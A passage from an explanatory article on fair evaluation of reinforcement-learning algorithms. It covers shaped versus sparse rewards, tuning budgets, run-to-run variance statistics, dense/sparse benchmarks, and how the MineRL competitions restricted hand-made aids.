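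Castro also asks researchers to state two discount factors, one for training and one for scoring. Atari agents usually train with a discount, but researchers score them on undiscounted points. The training discount can differ between algorithms, as long as the scoring discount is the same for all.

Some recent papers identify the exact version of the environment they used. Kim and colleagues give the commit hash (the identifier of a code snapshot) for ManiSkill, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. *WarpSAC* (2026) gives the same hash and scores those tasks by success rate.

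Papers also need to report small changes to a task. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) uses a ManiSkill task in which a robot arm pushes a peg into a hole, and states that it set the hole's clearance to make insertion easier. *WarpSAC* uses a task with the same name. Without the first paper's statement, a reader could easily compare the two success rates as if the holes were the same size.

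### Tune equally and test on other tasks

Knox and colleagues regard a shaping reward as part of the solution and accept designing it by trial and error. Those trials then count as tuning, so in the invented example B should also get 40 million samples to search for its own reward. Booth and colleagues' experiments suggest that B might well end up with a different reward.

Counting samples makes more sense than counting settings tried. An algorithm with many settings can test fewer combinations on the same budget, but anyone who uses it on a new task will have the same problem.

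A limit on tuning does not prevent overfitting to the test tasks. According to Castro, an early Atari study set aside five games for tuning, but researchers now often tune and test on the same games. Many also use only some of the games. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the choice of games.

Separating tuning tasks from test tasks is harder with shaped rewards, because a reward for stacking bricks is no use for opening a drawer. But a rule for writing rewards can carry over to new tasks. Researchers could use the tuning tasks to choose a rule, such as setting the potential to -0.1 times the distance between the object and its target. They could then apply that rule to the test tasks without trying alternatives. The result would measure how well the algorithm and the rule work together on a new task, with no hidden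 search for a better reward.

### Report the spread between runs

Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on the 26 games of Atari 100K. They then drew small random sets of these runs to see what a typical paper, with three to ten runs per game, might have reported. The median score varied so much that published comparisons could easily be wrong. For example, van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Rainbow may be better than Kielak's, although its published median was lower. With the median, it took about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

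They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. A few extreme games hardly affect it, and it needs fewer runs than the median. They also recommend a 95% confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap, which draws runs at random from each task, with repeats allowed, and calculates the interquartile mean, thousands of times over. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. These intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

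For a single task, even ten runs may be too few. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which DQN needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average.

The interquartile mean can mislead when runs either solve a task or fail completely, as often happens with sparse rewards. If two of ten unshaped runs succeed every time and eight never do, the average success rate is 20%, but the interquartile mean is zero because it drops both successful runs. Readers could wrongly conclude that the algorithm can't learn without shaping. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest plotting the share of runs above each score, which would show the two successes. For paired runs on one task, it is simpler to report how many runs reached the target and how many samples each of those needed.

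Castro, who also worked on that paper, now recommends giving less weight to averages over many games and more to results on each game. This is especially useful for comparing aids, because a shaped reward can help a lot on one task and hurt performance on another.

### Benchmarks with two rewards

A benchmark can make paired runs easier by supplying both dense and sparse rewards. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a benchmark for robots that work alongside people, offers a dense reward, a sparse reward, and a slightly delayed sparse reward. The Farama Foundation's version of Meta-World also offers a choice of two sets of rewards, but both are dense. The reward is part of the benchmark's definition, so a result on the dense version does not count as a result on the sparse one.

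*ROBEL* (2019), a set of tasks for low-cost robots, separates the training reward from the score. Agents usually train on a dense reward, but each task also has a sparse score without shaping and a separate test of success. *RLBench* (2019) gives a reward of 1 for completing a task and no other reward. This prevents hidden shaping in the standard reward, but researchers who want a shaped version for comparison have to write their own.

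Sparse and dense rewards do not always describe exactly the same task. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) defines both for a robot that has to reach a block. The sparse reward is 1 if the robot touches the block. The dense reward is 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres between the centres of the gripper and the block, but it is set to 1 when d is 3 cm or less. The dense reward therefore depends only on distance, not on whether the robot touches the block. Scoring the agents trained on each reward by whether they touch the block would solve this.

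Removing the dense reward from an existing task may also make learning from sparse rewards look easier than it is. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a task can keep a smooth structure that a learned potential function exploits. Results may not carry over to tasks that were sparse from the start.

### What MineRL's limits achieved

The MineRL competitions tried to limit hand-made aids through their rules. Teams trained agents to find a diamond in Minecraft using at most 8 million samples, or about 110 hours of play. The agents still had a lot of help, but all teams had the same recordings of human players and the same milestone rewards, which rose from 1 for a log to 1,024 for a diamond.

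In *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) describe how hard the first set of rules was to enforce. The organisers could easily limit samples and training time, but they had to read the teams' code to find hand-written behaviour, which took longer than they expected. All top nine teams simplified the set of actions, for instance by removing those that human experts rarely used.

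The 2020 rules were stricter. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* that teams could not engineer the reward, actions or observations by hand. Teams could add a curiosity bonus but not a bonus for finding a particular object. The organisers also used a neural network to turn the actions and inventory into lists of 64 numbers with no obvious meaning, so that nobody could write rules about them. In the final round, the organisers retrained every entry from scratch in a modified version of the game.

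These measures stopped teams from simplifying the actions by hand. Many teams instead used an algorithm to group the human players' recorded actions into a hundred or so typical ones. This method could work in other games with recordings. The top nine teams in the first round averaged 31.8 points in 2019 and 8.1 in 2020. The stricter rules probably explain much of this fall, although teams also had less computing time and worked during the pandemic.

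The rules could not keep out all knowledge of Minecraft. *SEIHAI* (2021) describes an entry that split the search for a diamond into five subtasks, in the order players make their tools, and trained a suitable agent for each. Guss and colleagues acknowledge that teams' knowledge of the game influenced such designs. The organisers also later disqualified the original winner for breaking the rules.

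In 2021, the organisers added an open track that allowed almost any technique and any amount of training. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, report the results for both. Two teams did well in each track:

| Team | Open track | Restricted track, final round |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 76.97 |

WinOrGoHome won the open track and X3 won the restricted one, so the order reversed, as with A and B in the invented example. WinOrGoHome's open entry used 20 hand-designed actions and a more elaborate reward, and found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes. No team found one in the restricted track.

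Both teams used different methods in the two tracks, so this is not a paired run. X3 programmed most of its open entry by hand and used learning only to chop down trees. WinOrGoHome's open entry also trained on 2.5 billion frames, over 300 times the restricted track's limit of 8 million samples. Its higher open score reflects both the aids and the extra training, and the results don't show how much each contributed. Applying the same limit to the open track would have come much closer to separating their effects.

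### When every unshaped run fails

If neither algorithm ever succeeds on the bare task reward, the paired run shows that both need help but not which needs less. Researchers can then make the task easier until at least one succeeds. Random play needs about 2 million samples to open the lock with 20 choices, but only about 2,000 to open one with ten. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the length of their bit strings in the same way, and testing only at 50 bits would not have shown that DQN succeeds at 13.

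Another option is to keep the task and reduce the shaping. The agent can train on

bare reward + w × shaping reward

with w at 1, 0.5, 0.1 and so on. If A stops learning at 0.5 and B at 0.1, B depends less on the shaping. But the result can be hard to interpret. Until the first success, the shaping may be the only reward the agent receives, and an algorithm that normalises its returns will scale a small reward back up. A change in w may then have almost no effect on one algorithm and a large effect on another. Removing whole stages of the reward, as Popov and colleagues did for the brick-stacking arm, avoids this problem.

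### When compute is short

Runs with the unshaped reward can use more samples than the rest of a study. For example, running two algorithms ten times each on ten tasks takes 200 runs. Repeating three of those tasks with the unshaped reward adds 60 runs, and if each has to be five times as long, they use as many samples as 300 of the original runs.

A small paired test is still much better than none. Researchers can choose a few tasks that need less compute before they see any results, so that they can't pick the ones that favor their method. Three tasks are too few to rank two similar algorithms, but they are enough to reveal a twentyfold effect of shaping if it is consistent. Researchers can also stop the unshaped runs at a fixed multiple of the shaped runs' length and report a lower bound on the effect.

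Some papers don't need unshaped runs. If the claim is only that an agent can do a task, the task score is enough. If a benchmark's reward is already the bare task reward, there is no shaping to remove. A paper can also limit its claim to the reward it used. In the invented example, A's inventors could skip the 20-million-step runs if they claimed only that A learns faster than B from their shaped reward, not that A learns to stack bricks in a million steps.
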